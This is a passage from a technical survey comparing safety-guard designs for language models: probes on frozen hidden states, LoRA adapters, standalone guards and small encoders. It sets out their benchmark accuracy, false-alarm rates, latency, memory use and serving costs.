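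The host's states may also contain information about what it is likely to write next. The team took 500 prompts with partial answers that were still safe, recorded SingProbe's score at the last token, and had the host continue each answer eight times. Another guard model judged the continuations. About 2% became unsafe in the lowest-scoring group, compared with 43% in the highest-scoring group. Much of this difference may come from information in the prompts, though, because 350 of the 500 partial answers came from exchanges that had originally turned unsafe and 150 from safe ones. A fairer test would compare different partial answers to the same prompt.

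A further experiment used 16 prompts with safe partial answers that could continue safely or unsafely. For each partial answer, the team generated 24 different next passages of 64 tokens. About 76% of the continuations from these passages were unsafe. After the team discarded the half of the passages with the highest SingProbe scores, the share fell to 53%.

### ADTGuard

*ADTGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) puts still more computation into the probe. The guard has 15.6 million trained parameters and reads the frozen Qwen3-8B Base, a model without chat training. For every token, a small router uses the prompt and the response so far to select four of the host's layers to read. One recurrent network processes the four vectors from shallow to deep. Another moves along the response and updates a running summary at each token, which gives the risk score.

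Choosing layers for each token appears to matter less than the name (short for adaptive depth-time) implies. In the team's record of one training run, layers 20 to 22 made up 73.45% of the router's choices. The router picks four layers per token, so three layers can make up at most 75%. It therefore chose those three almost every time and varied only the fourth. Adding the router to a simple probe raised F1 on finished responses by less than one point.

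Reading more than one layer helps somewhat. ADTGuard's F1 on finished responses was 91.3 with one layer per token and 93.7 with four, and more layers brought no further gain. SingProbe's AUC for unsafe responses rose only from 0.965 with the final layer alone to 0.968 with three layers, but its AUC for hallucinations rose from 0.775 to 0.796.

ADTGuard's training method made a bigger difference during streaming. Like SingProbe, it starts from labels for whole responses. In the first epoch, every token of an unsafe response has a target of 1. From then on, the targets depend on where the guard's own score rose in the previous epoch:

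target = β + (1 − β)c

Here c is the share of the total rise that had happened by that token, and β falls from 1 to 0 over the first four epochs. If a quarter of the rise had happened by token 50, that token's target in the second epoch, when β is 0.5, would be 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625. By the fourth epoch, a token before any rise has a target of 0.

On a test set of 467 safe and 533 unsafe responses, a version that kept the original targets flagged 137 safe responses during streaming and missed 10 unsafe ones. The version with changing targets flagged 38 safe responses and missed 31 unsafe ones. This is a clear improvement, but a false positive rate of 8% would still be high for a public chatbot. The method also relies on the guard's own earlier scores, so it could reinforce a consistent mistake about where harm starts.

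ADTGuard can check each token before releasing it, but users may still see some harmful content. In one example, a user asked for euphemisms to mock someone's weight. The guard stopped the answer at token 105 of 236, after the user had received four suggestions.

The guard has only 0.2% as many parameters as the host, yet it added 2.33 milliseconds per token. A request with 1,000 tokens of input and 1,024 of output took 21.7 seconds instead of 19.3, or 12% longer. SingProbe's overhead is below 0.5%, although it was measured on different hardware and with a different host. The guard's extra arithmetic is too small to explain a 12% delay. The more likely cause is the software, which ran many small operations one after another and copied each decision to the CPU, without the compilation that Zibakhsh and colleagues used for their speed tests.

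Wei and colleagues also report large leads over two other guards that read frozen states, one of them Kelp, but these leads are less convincing. In their test on Aegis 2.0, Kelp had an F1 of 48.7 with Qwen3-8B Base and 80.7 with Llama 3.1 8B. Ant Group's developers trained their own version of Kelp on another host and got 82.2 on the same dataset. The low score with Qwen may reflect a problem in how Wei's team adapted Kelp to that host.

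### How much adapting the host adds

Three groups have compared a classifier on frozen states with an adapted guard trained on the same data, and the gap between the two varies widely.

Elesedy and colleagues found that LoRA-Guard's adapters made only a small difference on BeaverTails. Without them, the guard is a linear layer on the host's final vectors. Its AUPRC was 0.02 to 0.03 lower than the full version's, and F1 differed by 2 to 4 points.

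At the standard threshold, most of the difference was in false alarms. In the earlier example of 1,000 pairs, the linear layer on the 8B host would catch about 519 of the 570 unsafe pairs and wrongly flag 129 of the 430 safe ones. With adapters, the host would catch about 502 and wrongly flag 65. Raising the linear layer's threshold would reduce its false alarms, but it would also miss more unsafe pairs. However, the linear layer's results varied far less between seeds than the adapters' did, with recall varying by at most 0.02 and the false positive rate by 0.01.

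Zibakhsh and colleagues found a much larger gap on Qwen3-0.6B. They trained a small neural network on the same three layers that SingProbe reads, using the same data and labels as ToRA. It averaged an F1 of 72.5 on responses and 81.3 on prompts, compared with 81.5 and 86.7 for ToRA. They take this as support for adapting the host's upper layers.

In Apple's tests on BeaverTails, the logistic regression and the LoRA guard differed in AUC by 0.01 or less on the two Qwen hosts, 0.05 on Gemma and 0.09 on Mistral.

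Part of the difference comes from how the methods were tested. Elesedy and colleagues trained and tested on the same dataset, where even a simple classifier can learn the annotators' habits. ToRA's average covers eight test sets, including some not in its training data.

The host's size probably matters too, but the evidence is mixed. SingProbe does better on the larger of Ant Group's two main hosts, and LoRA-Guard's linear layer improves slightly from 1 billion to 8 billion parameters. But in Apple's tests, the logistic regression was no better on false summaries with the 14-billion-parameter Qwen than with the 7-billion one. The model family made a bigger difference in those tests. The logistic regression scored 0.62 on false summaries with Mistral-7B and 0.83 with Qwen2.5-7B, which is about the same size. A simple probe that works on one host may therefore not work on another.

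The gap between the logistic regression and the LoRA guard also depended on the task. On hate speech, which often shows in a single sentence, the logistic regression stayed within 0.03 of the LoRA guard on every host. To detect a false summary, a guard has to compare particular claims with particular passages of the source. Nothing required the host to condense that comparison into one vector, and the LoRA guard's lead on this task grew to between 0.05 and 0.30.

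The design of the probe may be the most important factor. The network that Zibakhsh and colleagues trained has no attention of its own, whereas ToRA's guard path can attend to the whole conversation through the host's cache. The comparison therefore varies both whether the guard adapts the host's layers and whether it can do its own computation across tokens. SingProbe, which has an attention block, scored 77.6 on responses with the same host, about 5 points above the simpler probe, although its different training data may explain some of the gap.

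ADTGuard provides a cleaner test because the host stayed frozen throughout. A probe of about the same size that scored each token separately had an F1 of 87.3 on finished responses. F1 was 88.1 with the router and 92.8 with the two recurrent networks. Better use of the same frozen states therefore raised F1 by more than 5 points, over half of ToRA's lead over its simple probe.

Apple's results on Mistral support the same conclusion. On false summaries, the logistic regression scored 0.62, the side network 0.90 and the LoRA guard 0.92. The side network nearly matched the LoRA guard without changing any of the host's calculations. A simple probe seems to lack mainly the ability to relate tokens to each other, which a guard can gain either by adapting the host's layers or by adding small layers of its own.

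LoRA tuning may still have a small advantage. Wei and colleagues compared ADTGuard with Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, a standalone guard they had tuned with LoRA on the same training sets. Averaged over the five test sets, the tuned guard had an F1 of 86.4 on finished responses, and ADTGuard had 85.1. The largest difference, 4.2 points, was on WildGuard's test set. But Qwen3Guard had already been trained on much safety data before this tuning, so the advantage may not come from LoRA.

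None of these teams trained a side network like Apple's on ToRA's data and host. That experiment would show whether ToRA's extra arithmetic makes it more accurate than a small network with its own attention. The result would matter most for phones and laptops, which run the smallest hosts and where simple probes have done worst.

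## Accuracy compared with standalone guards

An adapter is of little benefit to an operator if it misses harm that a separate guard would catch. Most teams compare their adapters with guards that other companies trained on different data, so a difference in score often reflects the data more than the design.

Some standalone guards are encoders rather than large language models. *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) describes encoders of 145 to 209 million parameters that label a text and find personal data in it in one pass. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (Na, 2026) presents LeanGuard, a 395-million-parameter encoder with separate outputs for harm in the prompt, harm in the response, and refusal. By contrast, ExpGuard, from Choi and colleagues, is a 7-billion-parameter language model trained to recognise harm in finance, medicine and law.

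The table gives F1 for the unsafe class on a scale of 0 to 100. The last column is an average Na calculated over 13 test sets for the three tasks LeanGuard performs. Qwen3Guard-Gen is the version of Qwen3Guard that judges finished text, and "strict" means its "controversial" label counts as unsafe.

| Reported by | Guard | Parameters | Aegis 2.0 prompts | Aegis 2.0 responses | WildGuard prompts | WildGuard responses | 13-set average |
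|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* | Llama Guard 4 | 12B | 70.6 | 63.7 | 73.0 | 66.4 | – |
| | Llama Guard 3 | 8B | 76.4 | 66.1 | 76.4 | 69.5 | – |
| | WildGuard | 7B | 80.7 | 83.2 | 88.9 | 75.4 | – |
| | NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 guard | 8B | 86.8 | 87.6 | 81.6 | 77.5 | – |
| | Qwen3Guard-Gen, strict | 0.6B | 85.0 | 84.2 | 87.7 | 76.3 | – |
| | Qwen3Guard-Gen, strict | 8B | 86.1 | 86.1 | 88.9 | 78.9 | – |
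| Choi and colleagues | WildGuard | 7B | 80.8 | 83.5 | 88.7 | 75.8 | – |
| | ExpGuard | 7B | 83.7 | 82.7 | 86.1 | 78.3 | – |
| Minko and colleagues | Llama Guard 4 | 12B | 71.5 | 64.7 | – | – | – |
| | WildGuard | 7B | 81.5 | 82.7 | – | – | – |
| | NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 guard | 8B | 86.3 | 85.4 | – | – | – |
| | GLiNER Guard, compact | 147M | 80.2 | 75.7 | – | – | – |
| | GLiNER Guard Omni | 209M | 79.8 | 74.6 | – | – | – |
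| Na | GuardReasoner | 1B | – | – | – | – | 82.1 |
| | LeanGuard | 395M | – | – | – | – | 82.9 |

Only scores from the same team are directly comparable. Where two teams tested the same guard, their results differ by up to about two points, so a gap of that size between scores from different teams means little. Llama Guard 4 scores below its smaller predecessor in all four columns, and Qwen3Guard-Gen, with 0.6 billion parameters, beats both.

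None of the four teams tested Granite Guardian. Padhi and colleagues designed it partly for risks that these test sets leave out, such as answers that the supplied documents don't support.

### LR-GUARD

LR-GUARD, a guard from Islam and colleagues, is built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and has one adapter for the verdict and another for explanations on request. The team trained three versions, one on each of the Aegis 2.0, WildGuard and ToxicChat training sets, and ran each with three random seeds.

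LR-GUARD's teacher, ARBITER, writes out the harmless interpretation, the harmful one and the comparison that the guard handles with trained tokens. Training condenses the teacher's internal vectors for each of these passages into one vector h, does the same for the guard's matching tokens to get z, and reduces the sum over the three passages of

1 − cos(h, z)

which is zero when the two vectors point in the same direction. The guard also learns from the dataset's labels and from the probabilities the teacher gives to "safe" and "unsafe". If the teacher's verdict is wrong, the guard ignores that verdict and the teacher's comparison, and gives the two interpretations a quarter of their usual weight. The explanation adapter's errors also adjust the guard adapter during training, which pushes the guard to keep the information an explanation needs.

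The table compares LR-GUARD's F1 scores on prompts with those of guards trained on the same dataset. *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) describes LEG, a small encoder trained to label a prompt and highlight the words that make it unsafe.

| Training data | Guard | Parameters | Aegis 2.0 | WildGuard | ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | LR-GUARD | 8B host | 88.0 | 82.9 | 70.4 |
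| | NVIDIA's Aegis 2.0 guard | 8B | 86.8 | 82.1 | – |
| | LEG large | 304M | 87.5 | 79.0 | 70.0 |
| WildGuard | LR-GUARD | 8B host | 82.3 | 88.9 | 69.3 |
| | WildGuard | 7B | 81.9 | 88.9 | – |
| | LEG large | 304M | 81.6 | 87.7 | 61.7 |
| ToxicChat | LR-GUARD | 8B host | 79.4 | 73.8 | 83.7 |
| | ToxicChat-T5-Large | 770M | – | – | 82.2 |
| | LEG large | 304M | 78.0 | 67.5 | 78.6 |
| Meta's own data | Llama Guard 3 | 8B | 77.3 | 76.8 | – |

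F1 doesn't show some large differences in false alarms. In one run, the version trained on WildGuard's data flagged 40% of the safe prompts in Aegis 2.0 and caught 94% of the unsafe ones. The version trained on Aegis 2.0 flagged 16% and caught 90%. The WildGuard version flagged only 4% of XSTest's safe but suspicious-looking prompts.

On an H100 graphics card, LR-GUARD takes 70 milliseconds to reach its first verdict on a single prompt. It then repeats the verdict in a structured answer that lists the unsafe phrases, bringing the total to 505 milliseconds. Most of that time is spent writing the list, so an operator who needs only a verdict could stop after the first one. Adding an explanation raises the total to 2.8 seconds, compared with 9.8 seconds for the teacher. In batches of 50, the time per prompt falls to 25 milliseconds for the verdict and 61 for the structured answer. The team timed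 the guard by itself, not on a host that was also answering users.

The explanations do not reliably show why the guard made its decision. One annotator checked 100 of them and found that 72 preserved all three parts of the teacher's reasoning. In 15 cases, the comparison of the two interpretations contradicted the guard's verdict. An auditor relying on the explanations would sometimes read an argument for allowing a prompt that the guard had blocked, or for blocking one it had allowed.

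### Whether a guard needs to write out its reasoning

LR-GUARD does not write out its reasoning when it classifies. To test whether written reasoning helps, Na trained two versions of Llama 3.2 1B on the same 127,465 examples, one to write its reasoning before the verdict and one to write only the verdict. The average F1 was 81.35 with reasoning and 81.42 without. With T5-base, an older and smaller model, reasoning lowered the score from 80.0 to 73.0, though Na treats this result only as supporting evidence because such models have their own difficulties with long outputs.

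The published GuardReasoner-1B, trained to reason from the same examples through a longer procedure, scored 82.05. That procedure could therefore improve on the verdict-only model by about 0.6 points, but LeanGuard scored higher than both models without generating any text.

Na argues that the reasoning guard's verdict is fixed before it reasons. When he had the guard generate new reasoning for the same input several times, the majority verdict changed in only 5% of cases. That alone is weak evidence, because a guard whose reasoning reliably led to the right answer would also repeat its verdicts. A probe on the model's internal states provides better evidence. It gave the harmful label about the same confidence, 0.67, early in the reasoning and at the verdict.

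Islam and colleagues found similar results on a larger model. LR-GUARD beat its teacher in six of nine tests, and the two never differed by more than 1.5 points. Written reasoning may still help as training material, since LR-GUARD learned from it, but NVIDIA's guard, which uses the same Llama model and Aegis 2.0 data without a teacher or written reasoning, scores only about a point lower. Alderete and colleagues found a larger benefit from training on reasons placed after the verdict. These results give operators little reason to have a guard write out its reasoning before every verdict.

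Na also suggests that current test sets may be too easy for reasoning to help. Results could differ for policies that have several conditions or require looking something up.

The choice between these guards matters more when false alarms must be rare. At a false positive rate of 1%, LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful items while the reasoning guard caught 10.1%, although their average F1 scores differ by less than a point. The reasoning guard gives most items a score close to 0 or 1, which leaves little room to set a strict threshold.

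### What distorts a comparison

Training on data from the same source as the test can determine which guard scores higher. On WildGuard's test prompts, LR-GUARD beats Llama Guard 3 by 12 points when trained on WildGuard's training data but trails it by 3 when trained on ToxicChat's, with the same host and method in both cases. An operator whose users' prompts resemble none of these datasets will probably get a result closer to the lower figure. The same caveat applies to LoRA-Guard's lead over Llama Guard 3 on BeaverTails.

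Datasets also define harm differently, which can change how guards rank. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives WildGuard an F1 of 89.4 on the original Aegis test, against 70.3 for ShieldGemma 9B. On OpenAI Moderation, which is more permissive, ShieldGemma leads by 82.1 to 72.1. The Qwen team found disagreements over labels mostly in prompts, and suspects that some developers block doubtful prompts while others let them through because the host model may answer safely. The categories in a guard's input can also affect its accuracy. Ghosh and colleagues improved their guard's safe/unsafe decisions by adding narrower risks to the list, and they link the improvement to dangers such as phishing and malware that the core categories leave out.

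The choice of threshold can also put one guard ahead of another. For each test set, the Qwen team counted the better score from Qwen3Guard-Gen's strict and loose modes, which gave the 8B model an average of 90.0 on English prompts. PolyGuard, a multilingual guard of similar size with only one mode, averaged 87.0. If Qwen3Guard-Gen used the same mode for all seven test sets, it would average 86.2 in strict mode or 86.3 in loose mode, slightly behind PolyGuard. An operator can choose the mode that suits a service, but can't switch modes for each prompt according to which dataset it resembles.

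Finally, comparing an adapter on a large host with a small guard can favor the adapter. On Aegis 2.0 prompts, the LR-GUARD version trained on that dataset leads the 1-billion-parameter Llama Guard 3 by 38 points and the 8-billion-parameter version by only 11. But parameter count alone is a poor guide to accuracy, since the smallest Qwen3Guard-Gen stays within 3 points of the largest in every column of the first table.

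### Adapters against guards of the host's size

A fair test would use the same base model, data and threshold rule for the adapter and the standalone guard. No comparison here meets all three conditions, but two come close.

LR-GUARD and WildGuard are similar in size, and both were trained on WildGuard's training data. Both score 88.9 on WildGuard's test prompts, and LR-GUARD is 0.4 points ahead on Aegis 2.0. WildGuard was built on a different base model, Mistral 7B, and trained without a teacher like LR-GUARD's, so the tie doesn't isolate the effect of the adapter. It does show that freezing the host's weights need not reduce accuracy on prompts.

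NVIDIA's guard is an adapter, but it was tested as a separate guard. It has the same base model as Llama Guard 3 8B but different training data. On the five English prompt sets in the Qwen comparison that don't come from the Aegis project, NVIDIA's guard averages 82.4 and Llama Guard 3 81.6. NVIDIA's guard leads by 22 points on ToxicChat but trails by 24 on HarmBench, a collection of plainly harmful requests. On responses, again without Aegis 2.0, NVIDIA's guard averages 76.5 and Llama Guard 3 71.5.

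Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B does better still on those six response sets, averaging 83.2 in strict mode. It was trained on 1.19 million examples, while the whole Aegis 2.0 dataset has about 34,000, so training data is a more likely explanation for the gap than the use of an adapter. One of the six sets, which contains responses with reasoning text, also came from the Qwen team.

The evidence suggests that an ordinary LoRA guard on a host of 7 or 8 billion parameters is about as accurate as a standalone guard trained on similar data, at least in English. Its accuracy should be the same on a live host, because switching the adapter on produces the same calculation as running the guard separately. There is less evidence for designs that share more than weights. ToRA matched Qwen3Guard-Stream on one small host, while Activated LoRA's jailbreak detector was compared only with an ordinary LoRA version.

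### Specialist subjects and other languages

General guards can miss harm that depends on technical vocabulary. Choi and colleagues give the example of a request for ways to hide high "haircuts" when valuing assets. In finance, a haircut is a reduction in an asset's assumed value to allow for risk, so the user is asking how to mislead people about that risk. The team collected 2,646 technical terms from Wikipedia and had GPT-4o write harmful prompts around them. Their test set has 2,275 items from finance, medicine and law.

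| Guard | Prompts, F1 | Responses, F1 |
|---|---|---|
| ExpGuard | 93.3 | 92.7 |
| WildGuard | 84.4 | 77.4 |
| Aegis-Guard, defensive version | 82.9 | 87.2 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 71.1 | 84.2 |
| Llama Guard | 59.3 | 46.5 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | 0.5 | 0.6 |

ExpGuard leads partly because the team generated its training data in the same way as the test data. Without the specialist examples, its F1 on prompts falls to 85.3, about the same as WildGuard's. Its F1 on responses falls only to 92.0, so specialist data seems to matter much less when the input includes a response. The medical and legal labels are less certain because experts checked only the financial ones.

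Aegis-Guard's results are encouraging for adapters. NVIDIA trained its adapters on general safety data, and they raise the original Llama Guard's scores by 24 points on prompts and 41 on responses. Part of that gain probably comes from a lower threshold for labeling content unsafe, since the permissive version scored only 70.5 on prompts and 73.9 on responses.

Adapters can also inherit the language limits of their training data. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives NVIDIA's adapter-based guard an F1 of 95.4 on the English prompts of RTP-LX, a multilingual test of toxic text, but 21.1 on the Arabic prompts and 42.7 on average. WildGuard, a standalone guard, drops just as sharply, from 93.9 in English to 17.3 in Arabic. Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B in strict mode, whose developers translated their training examples into 15 more languages, drops only from 92.1 to 88.4.

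The drop in accuracy from English to other languages is smaller when the guard judges responses than when it judges prompts. On a multilingual response test, NVIDIA's guard scores 76.9 in English and 63.6 in Arabic. Its average across languages is 69.5, compared with 65.8 for Llama Guard 3. For an operator with users in many languages, the first criterion in choosing a guard is which languages it was trained on. SEALGuard and IndicGuard show that developers can train adapters for languages other than English.

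### Adapters against small encoders

LR-GUARD and LEG were trained on the same three datasets, so comparing them is the closest thing to a direct test. LR-GUARD scores higher in all nine combinations of training and test data. Its lead averages 2.2 points when both come from the same dataset and 3.4 when they don't. When both guards are trained and tested on Aegis 2.0, the lead is under half a point, less than the variation between LR-GUARD's training runs. The largest lead is 7.6 points, on ToxicChat after training on WildGuard's data. The 8-billion-parameter host therefore seems to help mainly with prompts unlike those in the guard's training data.

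LEG also highlights the words that explain its verdict, without generating extra text. To train it, Islam and Surdeanu asked GPT-4o-mini why each prompt was safe and, separately, why it was unsafe. They used the answers only if GPT-4o-mini rejected the false premise, and took the words that both answers shared. Hiding the word that LEG scored as most unsafe lowered its F1 on Aegis 2.0 prompts from 87.8 to 66.1, which is good evidence that the highlighted words affect its verdict. When both models have trained on Aegis 2.0, LEG picks out the unsafe words there slightly better than LR-GUARD, with an F1 of 79.6 against 77.7, but it does worse on the other two test sets.

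With a small host, the encoder may be more accurate. LeanGuard scored 82.9 on average, and the verdict-only Llama 3.2 1B scored 81.4 after training on the same examples. Na used LoRA for his heavier decoder models but doesn't specify whether this was one of them, so the result is better evidence about small language models than about adapters. LeanGuard's encoder was also a newer design.

The evidence favours the larger model on responses. In tests by Minko and colleagues, NVIDIA's guard leads the better of the compact GLiNER Guard models by 6 points on Aegis 2.0 prompts and by 10 on its responses. Both were trained on Aegis 2.0 data, though GLiNER Guard was also trained on other tasks. On PolyGuard's multilingual test set, GLiNER Guard Omni leads NVIDIA's guard by 71.7 to 57.5 on prompts but trails it by 58.9 to 64.4 on responses.

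Minko and colleagues attribute their encoders' weakness on responses partly to a short input window, which was 384 tokens in training. A short window doesn't weaken every encoder this way, at least on these test sets, because LeanGuard matched GuardReasoner-1B with a window of only 512 tokens.

None of these teams trained an adapter and a modern encoder like LeanGuard on the same prompts and responses, or tested an encoder against a guard that reuses the host's cache or internal states. For short English prompts similar to the training data, an operator has little reason to expect an adapter to beat a good encoder by more than a point or two. Minko and colleagues propose screening everything with an encoder and sending only the uncertain cases to a larger model. The host model with an adapter could serve as that larger model, without a separate 8-billion-parameter guard in memory.

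## Memory, computing time and maintenance

LoRA-Guard reports added parameters and ToRA reports added time per token, so their figures can't be compared directly. Guards can instead be compared by having each check the same hypothetical exchange, with a 2,000-token prompt and a 500-token response. The host model has 8 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each. Each parameter needs about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition, so the host itself does about 2 × 8 billion × 2,500 = 40 trillion operations.

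The table gives estimates of what each guard would add. They are calculated from parameter counts, not measured by the guards' developers, and they leave out attention.

| Guard | Added operations | Added weights | Added KV cache |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standalone guard, 8B | 40 trillion | 16 GB | about 310 MiB |
| LoRA adapter with its own pass | 40 trillion | 27 MB | about 310 MiB |
| ToRA's design, scoring every response token | 4 trillion | tens of MB | none |
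| Standalone encoder, 395M | 2 trillion | 0.8 GB | none |
| Side network | 0.4 trillion | 50 MB | small |
| Activated LoRA, 10 new tokens | 0.16 trillion | 27 MB | about 1 MiB |
| Logistic regression on one layer | 0.00002 trillion | 8 KB | none |

The adapter has rank 32 and covers the query and key matrices of Llama 3.1 8B, as in LoRA-Guard. The model stores 128 KiB of keys and values per token, so rereading 2,500 tokens uses about 310 MiB until the check ends. The ToRA row assumes that the guard's path runs through half the layers, as it does on the 0.6B host. The side network row uses 1% of the host's arithmetic, slightly more than Apple's team calculated for its own side network.

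At this length, attention would add only about 4% to the host's 40 trillion operations. In a conversation of 100,000 tokens, it would require more operations than everything else combined, and a second pass would require correspondingly more computation.

The figure for the encoder, LeanGuard, is optimistic for another reason. LeanGuard has a 512-token window, so it would have to process this exchange in about five pieces and could miss harm that depends on two of them together. Na suggests that the short window does well on public test sets because most of their examples are short or put the decisive content early.

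The two rows with 40 trillion operations are also based on a single check. A guard that checks the prompt first and the whole exchange later does 32 trillion operations and then another 40 trillion, unless it keeps the cache from the first check.

### Why the guard with fewer operations can be slower

The RTX A6000, the graphics card used in ToRA's tests, can read 768 GB per second from its memory and do about 155 trillion operations per second at its theoretical peak. These two numbers give the shortest possible time for each check, though real checks would take longer.

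With a single user, the host model takes at least 10.4 seconds to generate 500 tokens, because it loads 16 GB of weights for each token. A LoRA guard that rereads the exchange loads the weights once for all 2,500 tokens and takes at least 0.26 seconds. The guard doubles the arithmetic but adds only about 2.5% to the time.

For one user, the encoder could finish before Activated LoRA despite doing 12 times as many operations. Activated LoRA needs only 1 millisecond of arithmetic for its ten tokens, but the card takes 21 milliseconds to fetch the host's 16 GB. The encoder needs 13 milliseconds of arithmetic and 1 millisecond of fetching.

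On a busy server, Activated LoRA's ten tokens can join a batch for which the card is fetching the weights anyway, so they add little more than their 1 millisecond of arithmetic. The encoder still takes 13 milliseconds of the card's time because arithmetic already limited its speed. This ranking is predicted from the arithmetic, not measured. ToRA's 4 trillion operations also take more time as the server fills up.

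A second pass also delays other people's requests. Servers limit this delay by splitting a long prefill into chunks and mixing them with other users' decoding steps, but they still have to compute the whole prefill. Li and colleagues, who added Activated LoRA to vLLM, ran five ordinary LoRA adapters on a host's answer and found that the waiting time for the host's next answer also rose sharply.

Memory also limits the number of users. A second 8B model occupies 16 GB, which could otherwise hold the host's cache for about 122,000 tokens, or 49 conversations of this length. The adapter occupies 27 MB, enough for about 200 tokens. But an ordinary LoRA guard needs a second cache for each conversation it is reading, so a server that checks many conversations at once loses part of this memory saving.

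An operator can avoid most of this competition by running a standalone guard on a separate processor. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) describes such a guard for systems in which language models carry out tasks. The guard is a mixture-of-experts model, which activates only a few billion of its parameters for each token, and it answers with a single token. At 5 to 50 requests per second, the median check took 19 to 25 milliseconds, and the 90th percentile was 57 to 61 milliseconds. The inputs were at most 4,096 tokens long, and the times exclude network delay. A guard like this needs memory for all its parameters, including the inactive ones, so it needs more hardware than its operation count suggests.

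### Checks before, during and after the response

Checking the prompt delays the first word of the answer if the host waits for the verdict. In the example, a LoRA guard on an A6000 would add at least 0.21 seconds. A standalone guard on another GPU can process the prompt while the host starts on its answer, and the software can hold back the first tokens until the verdict arrives. Activated LoRA adds little delay because the host can reuse the prefill.

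For checks during the response, *SentGuard* (2026), which presents a guard that judges one sentence at a time, gives formulas for the total time. A response has N tokens in M sentences, the host writes v tokens per second, and each check takes D seconds:

one check at the end: N/v + D

host waits after every sentence: N/v + MD

host keeps writing during checks: N/v + (M − 1)Δ + D, with Δ = max(0, D − (N/M)/v)

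Here Δ is the part of a check that is still unfinished when the host completes the next sentence. In SentGuard's tests, the average response had 160 tokens in 16 sentences, and a check took 36 milliseconds. Pausing the host for every check therefore adds 576 milliseconds to the average response. If the host keeps writing during the checks, only the final 36 milliseconds are added, as long as the host writes no faster than about 278 tokens per second.

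The third formula assumes that the guard doesn't slow the host down, which is reasonable with two processors but not with one busy processor. The developers also calculated these times by replaying finished responses rather than measuring a live service.

For guards that check every token, *Predict, Don't React* uses the ratio of the guard's time per decision to the host's time per token. If the ratio is above 1, the guard falls further behind with each token. An 8B host on an A6000 needs at least 21 milliseconds per token, so a standalone guard that takes 10 milliseconds per decision would keep up with it. The same guard would fall behind if the host ran on a card three times as fast. ToRA cannot fall behind in this way because it scores each token in the same step that generates the next one.

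### Batching requests that use different adapters

A server with a LoRA guard receives some requests that need the adapter and others that don't. If it merged the adapter into the weights, it would have to process the two groups in turn. Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) tested this kind of switching in *S-LoRA*. Merging was faster than computing the adapter's contribution separately when there was only one adapter, but slower when there were more than two, mainly because the GPU was partly idle during switches.

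*Punica* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2023) showed how to process all the requests together. Every request uses the same host matrix W, so the server multiplies all the requests' vectors by W in one operation. It then sorts the requests by adapter. One kernel launch multiplies each group's vectors by its adapter's A, which reduces each vector from thousands of numbers to as many as the adapter's rank, 16 in the paper's tests. A second launch of the same kernel multiplies the results by that adapter's B and adds them to the output. Chat requests without an adapter need only the multiplication by W.

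Grouping works particularly well for a guard, because all of its requests use one adapter. On an A100 card, the two kernel launches took 37 microseconds for one request, 40 microseconds for 64 requests with the same adapter and 116 microseconds for 64 requests with different adapters. Punica generated 1,044 tokens per second with Llama 2 7B, compared with 1,140 for vLLM running the same model without adapters.

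S-LoRA extends the method to thousands of adapters. It keeps them all in the server's main memory and copies the ones it needs to the graphics card, where they share a pool of memory pages with the KV cache. Each page holds one vector, so a matrix of rank 16 takes 16 pages, as do the keys for 16 tokens. With Llama 7B on one A100, Sheng and colleagues served 8.05 requests per second with 5 adapters and 7.61 with 2,000. Keeping a separate merged model for each adapter gave 2.04 requests per second with 5 adapters and ran out of memory at 100.

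More recent measurements show a higher overhead. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Overloaded to Guaranteed*, studied servers that hospitals and government offices run themselves. With four adapters in use, latency was on average 94.5% higher than without adapters, and throughput was 44.6% lower. With Punica's kernels, latency was still 31.7% higher and throughput 23.8% lower.

These results are more relevant to guards than Punica's because Zhang's team had the model write only 8 tokens per request, so most of the work was prefill, as it is for a guard. In the Punica tests, Chen's team generated about 100 tokens per request. An adapter usually adds around 1% or less to the arithmetic, which is too little to explain the delay. Zhang's team attributes the delay to the software, which runs the host's matrices and the adapter's one after the other, although neither depends on the other's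 result. They propose running both at the same time on different parts of the card. In a chatbot with one guard, only the guard's requests would use an adapter, so the slowdown for the whole service should be smaller.

Decoding also slows down as the number of adapters in a batch grows. In *LoRazor*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran 256 requests through vLLM with Mistral 7B. A decoding step took 36 milliseconds when the requests used 8 different adapters and 80 milliseconds when they used 128. The step takes longer because vLLM reserves enough work slots for the whole batch for every adapter, so an adapter with 10 requests gets 16 slots when it needs only one. An operator with one to five guards is at the fast end of this range.

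LoRazor saves time by switching adapters off partway through an answer, which wouldn't help a guard that writes only one word. In the tests behind it, switching an ordinary LoRA adapter off during prefill reduced accuracy much more than switching it off during decoding. Activated LoRA works with the adapter off during most of the prefill because developers train it that way, so operators who already have an ordinary LoRA guard can't expect to convert it just by switching the adapter on later in the prompt.

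Memory for adapters becomes a problem only with large collections. In *LoRAForge*, Li and Voigt (2026) served 85 adapters for two hosts on one card. Holding all the adapters in the card's memory instead of loading them on demand raised throughput by a factor of 1.53. Compressing the adapters to about 7.7% of their parameters lowered average scores by at most 1.2 points out of 100. A company with a separate guard for each customer might need such methods, but a company with one guard would save only about 25 MB.

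### Replacing the guard

An operator can replace an adapter without retraining the host. Chen and colleagues estimate that copying an adapter for a 7B model from main memory to the card takes about 2 milliseconds, less than one decoding step. Keeping ten old versions of the example's guard would add only 0.27 GB.

An operator can also update a standalone guard without affecting the host, though each version of an 8B model takes up another 16 GB if every parameter has changed. Small encoders take up less space, and LeanGuard's results suggest that an operator could update one for a new policy with fairly little data. Its average F1 was 81.4 when trained on a quarter of the examples and 82.9 when trained on all of them.

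### Access to the host's weights

A standalone guard needs only the text of the conversation, so a company can put it in front of any chatbot, including one that it rents through another firm's interface. The other designs need more access:

- A LoRA guard needs the host's weights for training, and a server that can load the adapter.
- Activated LoRA also needs serving software that lets the adapter use the host's cache.
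- Probes and side networks have to read the host's internal states while it runs.
- ToRA needs control over the kernels that generate each token.

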